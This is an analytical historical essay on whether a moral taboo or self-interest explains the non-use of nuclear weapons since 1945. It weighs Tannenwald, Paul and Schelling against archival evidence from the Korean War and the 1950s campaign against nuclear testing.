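# The nuclear taboo: whether a moral norm or self-interest explains the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

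## What the nuclear taboo is said to explain

The nuclear taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons first, before an opponent has used them, is wrong and close to unthinkable. Some scholars hold that this belief helps to explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Others think that fear, military judgment and self-interest explain this without a taboo. The dispute does not cover how a state would respond to a nuclear attack on itself.

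Many people in the early Cold War expected nuclear weapons to be used again. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called thermonuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, meaning restraint that comes from fear of retaliation by the opponent or its allies. From the late 1950s, when the United States became vulnerable to Soviet nuclear weapons, each superpower had an obvious reason not to start a nuclear war with the other. Deterrence explains much less about wars against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. The United States fought such opponents in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, as did Britain in the Falklands, Israel in 1973 and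 the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The United States suffered a humiliating defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons.

In her influential article *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Nina Tannenwald added further oddities. Non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear states or their forces, as China did in Korea, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1991. Small countries do not live in daily fear of nuclear attack, although they could neither stop one nor retaliate. Sweden and Switzerland did not build nuclear weapons, although they were able to and had no American promise of protection. These cases suggest that governments widely expect nuclear restraint, but they do not show where the restraint comes from. Argentina's generals, for example, could have been counting on British scruples, British fear of world opinion, or the uselessness of a nuclear bomb in a fight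 over the Falklands.

### Five reasons to hold back

Fear of retaliation is the most familiar reason for not using nuclear weapons. The opponent may have nuclear weapons, an ally that has them, or another way to inflict serious harm in return. Nuclear weapons may also have little military use, perhaps because the enemy has no target that justifies one, the stockpile is too small to draw on, or conventional explosives would achieve the same result.

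A leader who thinks that the bomb would work and that nobody would retaliate may still worry about setting a precedent. Using it would make other states more likely to use nuclear weapons, which could later harm the leader's own state. Countries with strong conventional forces have the most to lose from such a precedent, since widespread nuclear use would cancel much of their advantage. A social penalty would come sooner, as allies and voters withdrew support and other governments condemned the act. Finally, a leader may have an internalized norm against nuclear use, refusing because he or she believes it is wrong and not because others would punish it.

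Under some conditions, these reasons would lead to different decisions. Fear of retaliation should fade when neither the opponent nor its allies can retaliate. A leader who thinks nuclear weapons are useless should reconsider when a good target appears. A leader who fears only the social penalty would use them if nobody could find out, while one who has internalized the norm would still refuse. Historians seldom find cases that separate the reasons this clearly, and most leaders probably had several at once.

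### Taboo, tradition or convention

A norm is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct, which is different from a regularity in behaviour. Most people sleep at night, for example, but no norm obliges them to. Tannenwald insists on this distinction and defines the taboo as the belief about non-use, not as non-use itself. Eight decades without nuclear war do not prove that anyone thinks using nuclear weapons is wrong.

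A taboo is an especially forceful norm. Drawing on anthropology, Tannenwald describes it as a prohibition that protects people from something dangerous, and she associates it with absoluteness and unthinking obedience. She concedes that the prohibition on nuclear use was not at first a taboo in this sense. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), she also lists ways it still fell short. No explicit law forbade all use of nuclear weapons, and some states could own them and openly prepare to use them, which distinguishes the prohibition from taboos such as the Hindu one on eating beef.

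She answers that the prohibition is a taboo because people believe it is one. Political and military leaders used the word from the early 1950s, and such a belief can affect what they do even if an anthropologist would reject the label. This argument has some merit, but the best-known early user of the word, President Eisenhower's secretary of state John Foster Dulles, was describing other people's belief in a taboo that he wanted to get rid of.

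T. V. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, prefers the more modest term "tradition of non-use", meaning a long-standing practice that states have come to treat as an obligation. He traces it to the weapon's horrendous effects, which the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s made clear, and to the damage that use would do to the user's reputation, including the bad precedent it would set. These concerns led governments to restrain themselves, which Paul calls self-deterrence. Each decision to refrain gave later leaders another reason to do the same, and the practice developed into an informal norm. Paul argues that calculations of consequences mattered more than ideas of proper conduct, though he thinks both contributed. He also argues that non-use served the great powers' interests by helping to make the nuclear states' monopoly look legitimate.

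Paul objects to the word "taboo" because people who live under a real taboo do not discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states write plans for nuclear use and their leaders have considered it in crises. The distinction matters because, as he argues in *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), a tradition can change under enough pressure. He took it as a bad sign that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons.

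Schelling spoke of a taboo, a tradition and even a curse, but his account rests mainly on the idea of a convention. A convention works because everyone expects everyone else to keep to it, even if nobody has signed anything, and it needs a line that all sides can see. "No nuclear weapons" is such a line, whereas a rule allowing small ones would leave unclear where small ends and give an army that had fired one no natural place to stop. The convention therefore covers nuclear weapons of every size. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, but people considered these as forbidden as the rest.

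Schelling found similar all-or-nothing lines elsewhere. During the Korean War, Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to targets, so that their raids formally began in North Korea. The United States did not attack the airbases in China. He also recalled a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it without argument. As far as he could tell, they felt that even good nuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way.

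A convention can rest on self-interest alone. Drivers, for example, keep to one side of the road without any moral feeling about the other. Tannenwald therefore treats the idea of a natural stopping point as a rival to her own account. She replies that people, not the technology, drew the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. They had to draw it and then defend it as bombs grew smaller, for years against the wishes of the American government. This is a fair reply about how the line arose, but leaders could still have wholly selfish reasons for respecting a line that moral campaigners had drawn.

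Schelling himself was unsure how much harm would follow from crossing the nuclear threshold. If Truman had used the bomb in Korea, the horror of Hiroshima might have returned with greater force, and the precedent would have done little harm. Or the world might have learned that nuclear weapons were effective military instruments, especially against opponents who had none, which would have made the precedent very harmful. Schelling admitted that nobody knows which to expect.

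### What Tannenwald claims

Tannenwald's thesis is narrower than the phrase "nuclear taboo" suggests. She calls the taboo "a necessary element in explaining the historical pattern of non-use", but does not regard it as the sole explanation or as the explanation of most of it. Her opponents are realists, who hold that power and material interest explain what states do and that norms merely reflect power and interest. To answer the realists, she has to show that norms had an effect of their own. She does, however, claim that without the stigma, some state would probably have used nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

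A norm could be necessary for the non-use of nuclear weapons and yet explain less than half of it. Governments have decided not to use these weapons a great many times since 1945, usually without effort, because they had no temptation to use them or because the other side could retaliate. A norm that was decisive in only three or four wars would explain few of those decisions, but it could still be the reason the record is unbroken.

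Tannenwald looks for evidence in what officials said in private. If material factors explain everything, their discussions should focus on escalation, targets, stockpiles and alternatives. If a taboo influenced them, they should mention it. She calls the taboo instrumental when officials worry about other people's disapproval, and substantive when they say that using the weapons is simply wrong or that "we just don't do things like this". She also asks who bore the burden of proof. In 1945 it fell on the few officials who had doubts about the bomb, and later it shifted to anyone who proposed using it.

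She considers the taboo explanation more powerful because it captures more of the evidence, and she points out that it allows for material interests while the realist explanation excludes norms. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an explanation that allows for two kinds of reason will nearly always fit at least as many documents as one that allows for only one of them. Cases where material reasons favoured using nuclear weapons and leaders still held back would support her view better.

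Tannenwald also argues that norms do more than forbid, and she separates three effects.

A regulative effect restrains people from doing what they otherwise would. For example, Dulles conceded in March 1953 that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb, though he wished it did not.

A constitutive effect shapes the categories and identities people think with. Her main example is the division of arms into "conventional weapons" and "weapons of mass destruction". A planner who has absorbed this division does not compare a small nuclear bomb with a very large conventional one on price and performance, because the planner sees them as different kinds of weapon.

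A by-product of the taboo is a permissive effect, in which attention to one forbidden weapon draws attention away from others. The United States and its allies ruled out nuclear weapons in the Gulf War of 1991 but used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear explosion. Tannenwald thinks the stigma on nuclear weapons helped make such alternatives acceptable.

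The constitutive effect makes it harder to separate the influence of norms from that of material facts, because a norm can produce a material reason for non-use. For example, an army may be unable to fight a nuclear battle because it never trained for one, and it may never have trained because its political leaders disliked the weapon.

### Cost, credibility and arguments over meaning

After Tannenwald, researchers increasingly contrasted "rationalist" explanations of non-use with "normative" ones. Many used survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a scenario. One of these studies, *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013), reported only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) argues that the contrast oversimplifies both kinds of explanation.

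They argue that rationalist researchers merge two separate mechanisms of deterrence, cost (the damage that retaliation would do) and credibility (the likelihood that the threatened state would retaliate). A threat can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation threatened annihilation, but critics doubted that any president would carry it out, since in a crisis he would have to choose between surrender and suicide. Strategists who think fear of the damage will deter an attack conclude that a modest arsenal is enough, while those who worry about credibility want a range of weapons that a president might plausibly fire.

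On the normative side, Goddard and Larkin criticize researchers for treating norms as fixed rules, strong or weak, and neglecting contestation, the process by which people argue over what a norm means. In the 1980s American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on instruments of mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that if slaughter was the objection, the moral course was to build more accurate weapons that killed fewer bystanders. Both sides appealed to noncombatant immunity, the principle that civilians must not be deliberately attacked, but reached opposite conclusions about the bomb.

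Precise, low-yield nuclear weapons show why these distinctions matter. The Minuteman III missile carries a warhead with the force of 300,000 tons of TNT, and about half of such warheads would land within 120 to 200 metres of the target. Crews can set the newer B61-12 bomb to as little as 300 tons, and about half of these bombs may land less than five metres from the target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. The low figure assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which limits fallout. Goddard and Larkin warn that any nuclear weapon used on a dense city would still cause enormous destruction.

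| Mechanism | Why leaders hold back | Likely effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nuclear war would do unacceptable damage | Use becomes more likely, because the damage and the expected reply both shrink |
| Credibility | Opponents believe the threat of a nuclear response | Use becomes less likely, because a limited threat is easier to believe |
| Taboo | Any nuclear weapon is uniquely objectionable | No change |
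| Noncombatant immunity | Nuclear weapons kill civilians indiscriminately | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
| Contestation | People argue over which norm applies | Either, depending on who wins the argument |

Deterrence and norms therefore each yield more than one prediction about these weapons. The two deterrence mechanisms could operate at once because they partly concern different states. Using a precise weapon has fewer drawbacks, which tempts the state that owns it, while the threat to use it is more believable, which restrains the opponent. The taboo and noncombatant immunity conflict more sharply. A small bomb aimed at a remote silo weakens an objection based on civilian deaths but not an objection to nuclear weapons as such.

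### An illustration with numbers

The following is only an illustration, with invented figures. Suppose that a leader uses a nuclear weapon if

G > pR + F + S + M

where G is the military and political gain, p the chance of retaliation, R the cost of that retaliation, F the precedent cost, S the social penalty and M the weight of the leader's own moral refusal. Lack of military usefulness appears as a low G. Credibility and cost, which Goddard and Larkin want to keep apart, appear as p and R.

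If the opponent in a war cannot hit back, p = 0. With G = 10, F = 3, S = 5 and M = 4, the right-hand side is 12, which is more than the gain, so the leader does not use the bomb. S and M both depend on the norm, and without them the total would be 3 and the leader would use it. The leader would also use it without F, because S and M add up to only 9. Each of the three terms is therefore necessary here, and none is sufficient. This fits Tannenwald's claim that the taboo was necessary but not the sole explanation.

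If there is a one per cent chance that the opponent replies with a strike that does 1,000 units of harm, pR rises to 10, and adding F brings the total to 13 before opinion or morals are counted. The leader would hold back whether S and M were large or zero. Likewise, if the bomb has no good target and G is only 2, the harm from setting a precedent is enough on its own to prevent use. In either case, an observer who sees only that the leader held back learns nothing about the norm.

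One of the formula's two difficulties concerns S, which is a selfish reason. A leader who dreads losing allies and votes need not care whether nuclear use is wrong. But the allies and voters would not punish the act unless they thought it wrong, so S exists only because other people hold the norm. Tannenwald counts this kind of restraint as the taboo working instrumentally. Paul places reputation under the logic of consequences, in which leaders weigh what they would gain and lose. The two could agree on every fact about a cautious president and still give the explanation different names. Where S explains the restraint, the choice between a norm and self-interest is therefore a false one, and it is better to ask whose belief restrained whom. F is somewhat similar, since a single use sets a precedent only if people already see a line for it to cross.

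The other difficulty is that a person who holds a taboo in the strict sense would not assign M any value, whether 4 or something much higher, and then add up the column. They would never think of the option, or would dismiss it at once. Harald Müller, whom Goddard and Larkin quote, accordingly holds that a taboo permits no exceptions. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery answer that people have a taboo against killing and still allow it in self-defence. On Müller's definition, every document in which officials compare nuclear options is evidence against a taboo, including many of the documents on which Tannenwald relies. A perfect taboo would leave hardly any documents, so it would be hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in a useless weapon.

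These difficulties limit what history can settle, but some wars are better evidence than others. Wars between nuclear powers are poor evidence, because pR may outweigh everything else. The useful cases are wars in which retaliation was unlikely and using the bomb could still have brought a real gain. Tannenwald chose Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991 largely because retaliation was unlikely. She reasoned that if mutual destruction can explain non-use, no taboo is needed to explain it. In each of these wars, the relevant evidence is what officials said to one another about the bomb when they expected no nuclear retaliation, and whether they talked about targets, later wars, other people's outrage, or right and wrong.

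## From Japan in 1945 to the Korean War

In 1945 American officials hardly debated whether to use the atomic bomb, and Tannenwald calls the outcome almost a non-decision. The officials had long expected to drop any finished bomb on Germany, and when Germany surrendered first, most of those who knew about the project assumed that Japan would be the target. Some scientists and a few officials had misgivings, especially about using the bomb without warning, but it was up to them to argue against its use, and few people listened. Henry Stimson, who was secretary of war in 1945, wrote two years later that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons of modern war".

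Older norms, including noncombatant immunity, applied to bombing cities, but by August 1945 they restrained very little. American aircraft had already burned Japanese cities with incendiaries, so the atomic bomb seemed like a continuation of that campaign. Eighty per cent of Americans approved of its use afterwards. Japan therefore serves as a baseline. Nobody could retaliate in kind, leaders saw a large gain, no norm specifically against nuclear weapons existed, and the United States used them. By 1950 opinion had changed, but so had the strategic situation. The Soviet Union had acquired the bomb, and Korea was a limited war far from the places Washington cared about most. The contrast between nuclear use in Japan and restraint in Korea therefore does not by itself prove that a norm had appeared.

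### Truman's war

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. According to Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, the United States then had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to drop them on the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had tested its first device ten months before the invasion. It could reach the United States only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling a weapon into a harbour.

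On the first evening of talks about the Korean War, President Truman asked the air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, whether American planes could knock out Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, with atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war, and nobody in the room objected. That summer he sent bombers to Britain and then to Guam, carrying atomic bombs without their nuclear cores. The *New York Times* reported the flight to Guam in advance, probably because Secretary of State Dean Acheson had arranged a leak.

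If the bombers were meant to keep China out of the war, they failed. They had gone home before Chinese troops began to cross into Korea, and by late November those troops were driving the United Nations force back. China had no nuclear weapons, and the United States had by far the most. What China's leaders expected when they attacked cannot be learned from American files. Dingman thinks Chinese intelligence may not have noticed the bombers. China's leaders may have counted on American scruples, on Soviet support, or on the difficulty of bombing scattered infantry. They may also have thought that an American army on their border was worse than the risk of nuclear attack.

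On 30 November 1950 reporters asked Truman whether he might use the atomic bomb. In the transcript kept by the Truman Library (1950), he answered that there had "always been active consideration of its use". He added that he did not want to see it used, because it was a terrible weapon that killed innocent men, women and children. He then said that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons. The White House explained the same day that only the president could authorize their use and that he had not done so. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was still alarmed enough to fly to Washington.

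Truman objected on the principle of noncombatant immunity, because he believed the bomb could not be used without killing civilians. A public statement is poor evidence of a president's motives, but this one was at least unscripted, and it weakened the threat he had just made.

Dingman concludes that Truman and his senior advisers never seriously considered using the bomb in the first weeks of December, when the military situation was at its worst. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to assure Attlee that the United States had "no intention" of using it unless it was needed to cover an evacuation or prevent a "major military disaster". A similar rule was still in force in April 1953, according to *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), a paper by the National Security Council's planners published by the Office of the Historian. The written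 rule for chemical, biological and radiological weapons was stricter than the one for atomic weapons, allowing them only in retaliation.

In April 1951 Truman came closer to using the bomb. Fearing that the Soviet Union and China were about to widen the war, he arranged for the air force to receive nine complete atomic bombs and for bombers to carry them across the Pacific. He told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that he had not authorized their use and hoped he would never have to. He also did not want to waste them on indecisive strikes inside Korea. General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander, received authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside the peninsula. Truman was evidently reluctant, but he had not ruled out first use.

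### Eisenhower and the "tabu"

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, determined to end the stalemate. By Tannenwald's figures, the stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, and it now included weapons for the battlefield. On 11 February Eisenhower proposed considering these weapons for Kaesong, which was full of Chinese and North Korean troops and which both sides had treated as off limits during the truce talks. Dulles, his secretary of state, raised "the moral problem" and complained that the Soviet Union had managed to set atomic weapons apart from all others. He wanted to break down this "false distinction", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Eisenhower remarked that allies who objected to the bomb could be asked for three or more extra divisions instead.

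The famous remark about a taboo comes from a special meeting of the council on 31 March 1953. Seven civilian consultants on security spending attended, and one of them, Deane Malott, said that the United States ought to use a couple of atomic weapons in Korea. Eisenhower replied that perhaps it should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious, because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war between the superpowers. He and Dulles nevertheless agreed completely that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed".

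These are the words of the note-taker, S. Everett Gleason, who drafted the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) a week after the meeting. He was paraphrasing, so it is uncertain which of the two men said "tabu", or whether either did. The published version also omits the end of Dulles's next point, that the United States was spending vast sums on "weapons we cannot use". The government kept that clause secret until 1996. It appears in the National Security Archive's fuller copy, *Discussion at Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953).

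Eisenhower kept pressing, asking on 6 May whether four North Korean airfields might make a good test of an atomic bomb. He said he had become convinced that the bomb must count as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Omar Bradley, doubted that the airfields were suitable, according to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). A week later Eisenhower suggested that using atomic weapons against Chinese dugouts might be cheaper than shipping conventional ammunition across the Pacific.

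On 20 May the Joint Chiefs recommended that, if the truce talks failed, the United States should extend the war beyond Korea and use the atomic bomb. The council adopted their plan as a "general guide". Tannenwald reports from the archives that troops would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts, so that atomic weapons could then hit them in the open. The planners thus included the first use of gas as well, although the formal rule forbade it.

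### Targets and stockpile

Military officers often argued that Korea offered few good targets. This well-documented argument supports a materialist explanation, one that needs no norm. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records that in late March 1953 General J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, told diplomats that Chinese troops were dug in along a 150-mile front. Tests the week before had shown that well-entrenched men could survive very close to an atomic explosion. Practice missions in 1951 had also shown how hard it was to find large bodies of troops in time to bomb them.

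Others saw plenty of targets. In *The 66th CCF Army at Taechon, Korea, as an Atomic Target*, a 1951 study for the Far East Command, Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues concluded that one bomb, exploded in the air on the night of 25 November 1950, could have destroyed a Chinese army of three divisions as a coordinated force. Their conclusion depended on the army being where American intelligence had placed it, and they rated that intelligence as poor.

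Tannenwald suspects that whether officers found targets for the bomb depended on whether they wanted to use it. But Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers and was ready to lead an atomic campaign in Asia, opposed using the weapons in Korea in December 1950. Eisenhower doesn't fit the pattern either. He admitted on 31 March that Korea had few good tactical targets, yet still thought the bomb worth using if it brought a substantial victory. He was the bomb's strongest advocate in the room, so the scarcity of targets was probably not an excuse.

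She also traces the army's unreadiness for a nuclear battle partly to Truman's dislike of the weapon. But General James Gavin, who promoted battlefield nuclear weapons, blamed both moral qualms and "old thinking" that reserved the bomb for strategic attacks, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

The shortage of targets in Korea did not extend to China. The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on 13 May officers described atomic weapons as "highly advantageous" for operations outside Korea. So although the shortage can explain why the United States did not use them against Chinese trenches in Korea, there must be another reason it did not use them against Manchurian airfields.

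The small stockpile was another material reason not to use nuclear weapons, and a serious one in 1950. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep their bombs for Europe and feared that using a few without decisive effect would make the rest less frightening. By 1953 this argument was much weaker, though planners still listed depletion of the stockpile as a disadvantage.

### The Soviet Union and the danger of a precedent

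The records from 1953 support fear of Soviet entry as an explanation more than Tannenwald allows. She writes that Eisenhower and Dulles seemed far more concerned about the taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. Yet on 20 May Eisenhower said that his "only real worry" about the expanded war was Soviet intervention. He spoke of Soviet air attacks on the almost defenceless cities of Japan and of a global war starting in Manchuria, according to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). The remark concerned a wider war with China rather than a single bomb on Kaesong, but the council adopted the plan for the wider war.

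Other officials specifically considered the risk of nuclear retaliation. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, warned in March that the Soviet Union might reply in kind. Collins pointed out that Pusan and Inchon, the ports that supplied the United Nations force, were ideal atomic targets. About 80 per cent of supplies had come through Pusan in 1950, according to the Nautilus Institute's summary of *Tactical Employment of Atomic Weapons* (1951). Soviet bombers could therefore make an American president hesitate by threatening these ports, even if they could not reach American cities. This makes Korea a less clear test of the norm than it seems when one considers only the threat to those cities.

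Tannenwald finds only scant evidence that officials in this period worried about setting a precedent by showing that nuclear weapons were usable. The planners' April paper nevertheless listed the precedent among the military disadvantages, because United Nations ports and airfields made better targets than anything the enemy had. This concern was self-interested, since the precedent might hurt American troops in the same war.

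### Opinion abroad and private scruples

Allied opinion comes up in nearly all these discussions, and there is strong evidence that it mattered, but it is harder to say which explanation it supports. British opposition was a social penalty that grew out of a norm if ministers thought the bomb wicked, but if they feared a Soviet attack on London, Washington was deferring to its allies' self-interest. Eisenhower described fear on 31 March when he said the allies expected to be the battleground. The April paper likewise predicted that allies would object if they thought the bomb would be ineffective, unnecessary or likely to spread the war. *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), a memorandum by Canadian diplomats held by the University of Toronto, noted the public's special anxiety about the bomb but also warned against wasting it in an area of secondary importance.

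Walter Bedell Smith, who was standing in for Dulles in May 1953, expected the NATO alliance to fall apart temporarily if the United States took the war to China, but he thought the allies would come back after a quick victory. This suggests that he saw allied outrage as a harm the United States could perhaps accept. His forecast covered blockade, bombing and atomic weapons together, so it does not show how much of the damage to the alliance he expected atomic weapons alone to cause.

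Asian opinion is better evidence for a norm. In November 1950 a State Department official wrote that even if an atomic attack had exactly the same military results as a conventional one, its effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". He wrote that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Because his comparison assumed equal military results, it isolated the stigma attached to the bomb itself. Diplomats at the United Nations also reported the accusation that Americans would use methods of mass destruction on Asians but not on Europeans. American leaders had less to fear from public opinion at home. *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War*, in the Small Wars Journal, reports that in November 1951 a majority of Americans supported using atomic weapons in Korea.

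Personal scruples would be evidence of an internalized norm, but the documentary evidence for them is the weakest. In a book published in 1967, Ridgway called using nuclear weapons for anything short of retaliation or national survival "the ultimate in immorality". Dean Rusk, an assistant secretary of state during the war, recalled decades later that attacking Chinese cities would have left Americans with the mark of Cain, and that Truman "never spent an instant even thinking about it". If Rusk meant atomic use in general, his claim conflicts with the sending of atomic bombs across the Pacific in 1951. Rusk also recalled that Truman refused to use an atomic bomb on a dam on the Yalu River after the largest conventional bomb had barely scarred it. This case would be telling because there was a real target and no conventional substitute, but it too rests on memory.

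Nitze's statements show how hard it is to infer motives. In the official discussion of March 1953, he said that no unshakeable policy barrier prevented the use of nuclear weapons, and he weighed the advantages against the disadvantages. In a private letter of 1954, he described the weapons as "offensive to all morality". Perhaps he recast his moral objections in terms that generals respected, or perhaps those objections did not guide his advice.

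### Leaders who resented the norm

The best evidence for Tannenwald's argument comes from Eisenhower and Dulles, who wished the norm did not exist. They complained about it in secret, wanted the freedom to use the bomb, and had nothing to gain by inventing an obstacle that weakened their own case. A president who praises restraint, by contrast, gains credit for it and may have acted for other reasons. Neither Eisenhower nor Dulles seems to have felt much moral reluctance himself, so their complaints suggest that they were worried about other people's disapproval.

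Dulles had said much the same to the council in February, which makes it less likely that he was just giving a polite excuse for inaction to impatient consultants who had been asking why the State Department stood in the way. Complaints by the weapon's professional promoters deserve more suspicion. Gavin wrote in 1958 that Korea had offered worthwhile targets if Americans had had "the moral courage" to strike them. It suited him to blame squeamish politicians rather than any defect in battlefield nuclear weapons.

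Leaders' resentment of the constraint shows that they believed it existed, but doesn't prove that it determined their decisions. A materialist can accept the "tabu" memorandum in full and still argue that Eisenhower weighed allied anger as one drawback among several, alongside Soviet bombers and a lack of worthwhile targets. Tannenwald largely agrees about how he reasoned, since she holds that the taboo worked instrumentally for him and Dulles. But she also makes the stronger claim that it prevented a casual resort to the bomb and allowed time for other things to happen. The records support this claim for February and March, when officials repeatedly treated opinion as something they had to change before they could act, but by May the same officials were approving a plan for atomic war.

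### An untested plan

The armistice of 27 July 1953 came before Eisenhower had to decide. He had asked what preparations would be needed to start the operation in May 1954, and wanted to use the months before then to get the allies used to the idea. If the talks had collapsed, he might have carried out the plan, and Korea would now be known as the war in which the norm failed. He might also have backed away when he had to give the order. He later wrote in his memoir that he had been prepared to use atomic weapons, but this does not prove that he would have used them.

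Dulles claimed in 1956 that a nuclear warning had made China settle. Dingman calls this claim doubly deceptive, and Barnes, in *Ending the Korean War*, also reconsiders the traditional story built on it. Even if Dulles was right, the threat's success would be weak evidence for the norm, since China would have given way because it thought the United States might break that norm. If he was wrong, China settled for its own reasons, and the timing of that decision still partly explains why nuclear weapons were not used in Korea.

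## The campaign to stigmatize nuclear weapons, 1945–1968

After the Korean War, senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. General Gavin agreed in 1958, citing their cost, their effectiveness against enemy weapons and their ease of handling. Dulles told the National Security Council in 1957 that he accepted the "ultimate inevitability" of treating them as conventional.

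New weapons have usually caused outrage and then spread. The main exception was poison gas, which armies used heavily in the First World War but largely avoided in the Second. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists suggested in the Franck report that the bomb might also go largely unused, because public opinion would disapprove of it.

The comparison with gas soon worried the American government. When radiation deaths were reported from Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, played down the evidence. In 1946 Harvey Bundy, a former aide to Stimson, wrote that the plan had been to explode the bomb high enough to limit radioactive poisoning, so that nobody could accuse the United States of using gas. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Tannenwald cites, doubts this, because officials had thought little about radioactivity before Hiroshima. Bundy's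 account is better evidence of what worried officials after the bombing than of why they chose the height.

Stigmatization is the political effort to make a weapon or practice disreputable however it is used. Tannenwald describes four ways the nuclear taboo grew: pressure from social movements and international organizations, attempts by states to discredit their rivals' weapons, the convictions of individual leaders, and repeated non-use.

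### A separate category

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and all others "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who had drafted this language two months earlier, later recalled that he had mainly meant biological weapons. In August 1948 another UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable effects.

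Although the definition banned nothing, it grouped the atomic bomb with poison gas, which governments had already outlawed, and separated it from the incendiaries that had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid. An American official had supplied the wording, so the protesters and small states of the next decade built on a distinction the great powers had helped draw.

### Fallout and the test-ban movement

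The public took little interest in the bomb until the early 1950s. The largest early campaign was the Stockholm petition of 1950, which called for a ban on nuclear weapons and, according to Tannenwald, gathered 500 million signatures. The communist-led World Peace Council started it, and communist governments organized much of the signing, so the total is a poor measure of how many people freely supported a ban.

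On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its force was equal to about 15 million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Its 23 crewmen fell ill, and one died that September. Scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in milk products and animal bones. Fallout gave people who had no part in the Cold War a personal reason to object to nuclear weapons.

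A protest movement spread through Japan, Western Europe and North America. In April 1957 the physician Albert Schweitzer broadcast a "Declaration of Conscience" against testing. That November the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy advertised in the *New York Times*. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament made the moral case to a meeting of 5,000 people in February 1958. Some protesters sailed into the test zones. Tannenwald argues that the movement made people think of the bomb less as a large explosive and more as a kind of poison, the comparison Groves had tried to prevent.

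A parent who opposed nuclear tests because of strontium in milk might still have wanted the air force to use nuclear weapons against an invading army. But opposition to testing and opposition to use did grow together. American polls began to show majorities for a policy of no first use in the mid-1950s, before most leaders considered one. An American intelligence estimate of 1955 reported growing pressure on governments to ensure that nobody used nuclear weapons in war. In August 1958 Eisenhower replied to advisers who favoured testing that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their tests that year. Eisenhower's remark is good evidence that the movement affected testing, but only indirect evidence about its effect on use.

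### Washington's effort to make the bomb ordinary

Eisenhower and Dulles had meanwhile set out to remove the "tabu" they had complained about in March 1953. Under a policy paper adopted that October, the armed forces were to treat nuclear weapons as "available for use as other munitions". In December 1954 NATO accepted first use of battlefield nuclear weapons against a conventional Soviet attack. A White House memorandum (1954) from that month records Eisenhower insisting that, if American forces were to stay in Europe, the United States would remain free to use nuclear weapons first.

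At a press conference in 1954, Dulles presented atomic weapons as merely more destructive than earlier ones and pointed to the Allied bombing of German cities. In 1957 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that new designs could largely confine the damage to chosen targets. Western governments also watched peace groups, tried to disrupt the scientists' Pugwash meetings, withheld information about radiation, and spread propaganda, some of which they knew to be false.

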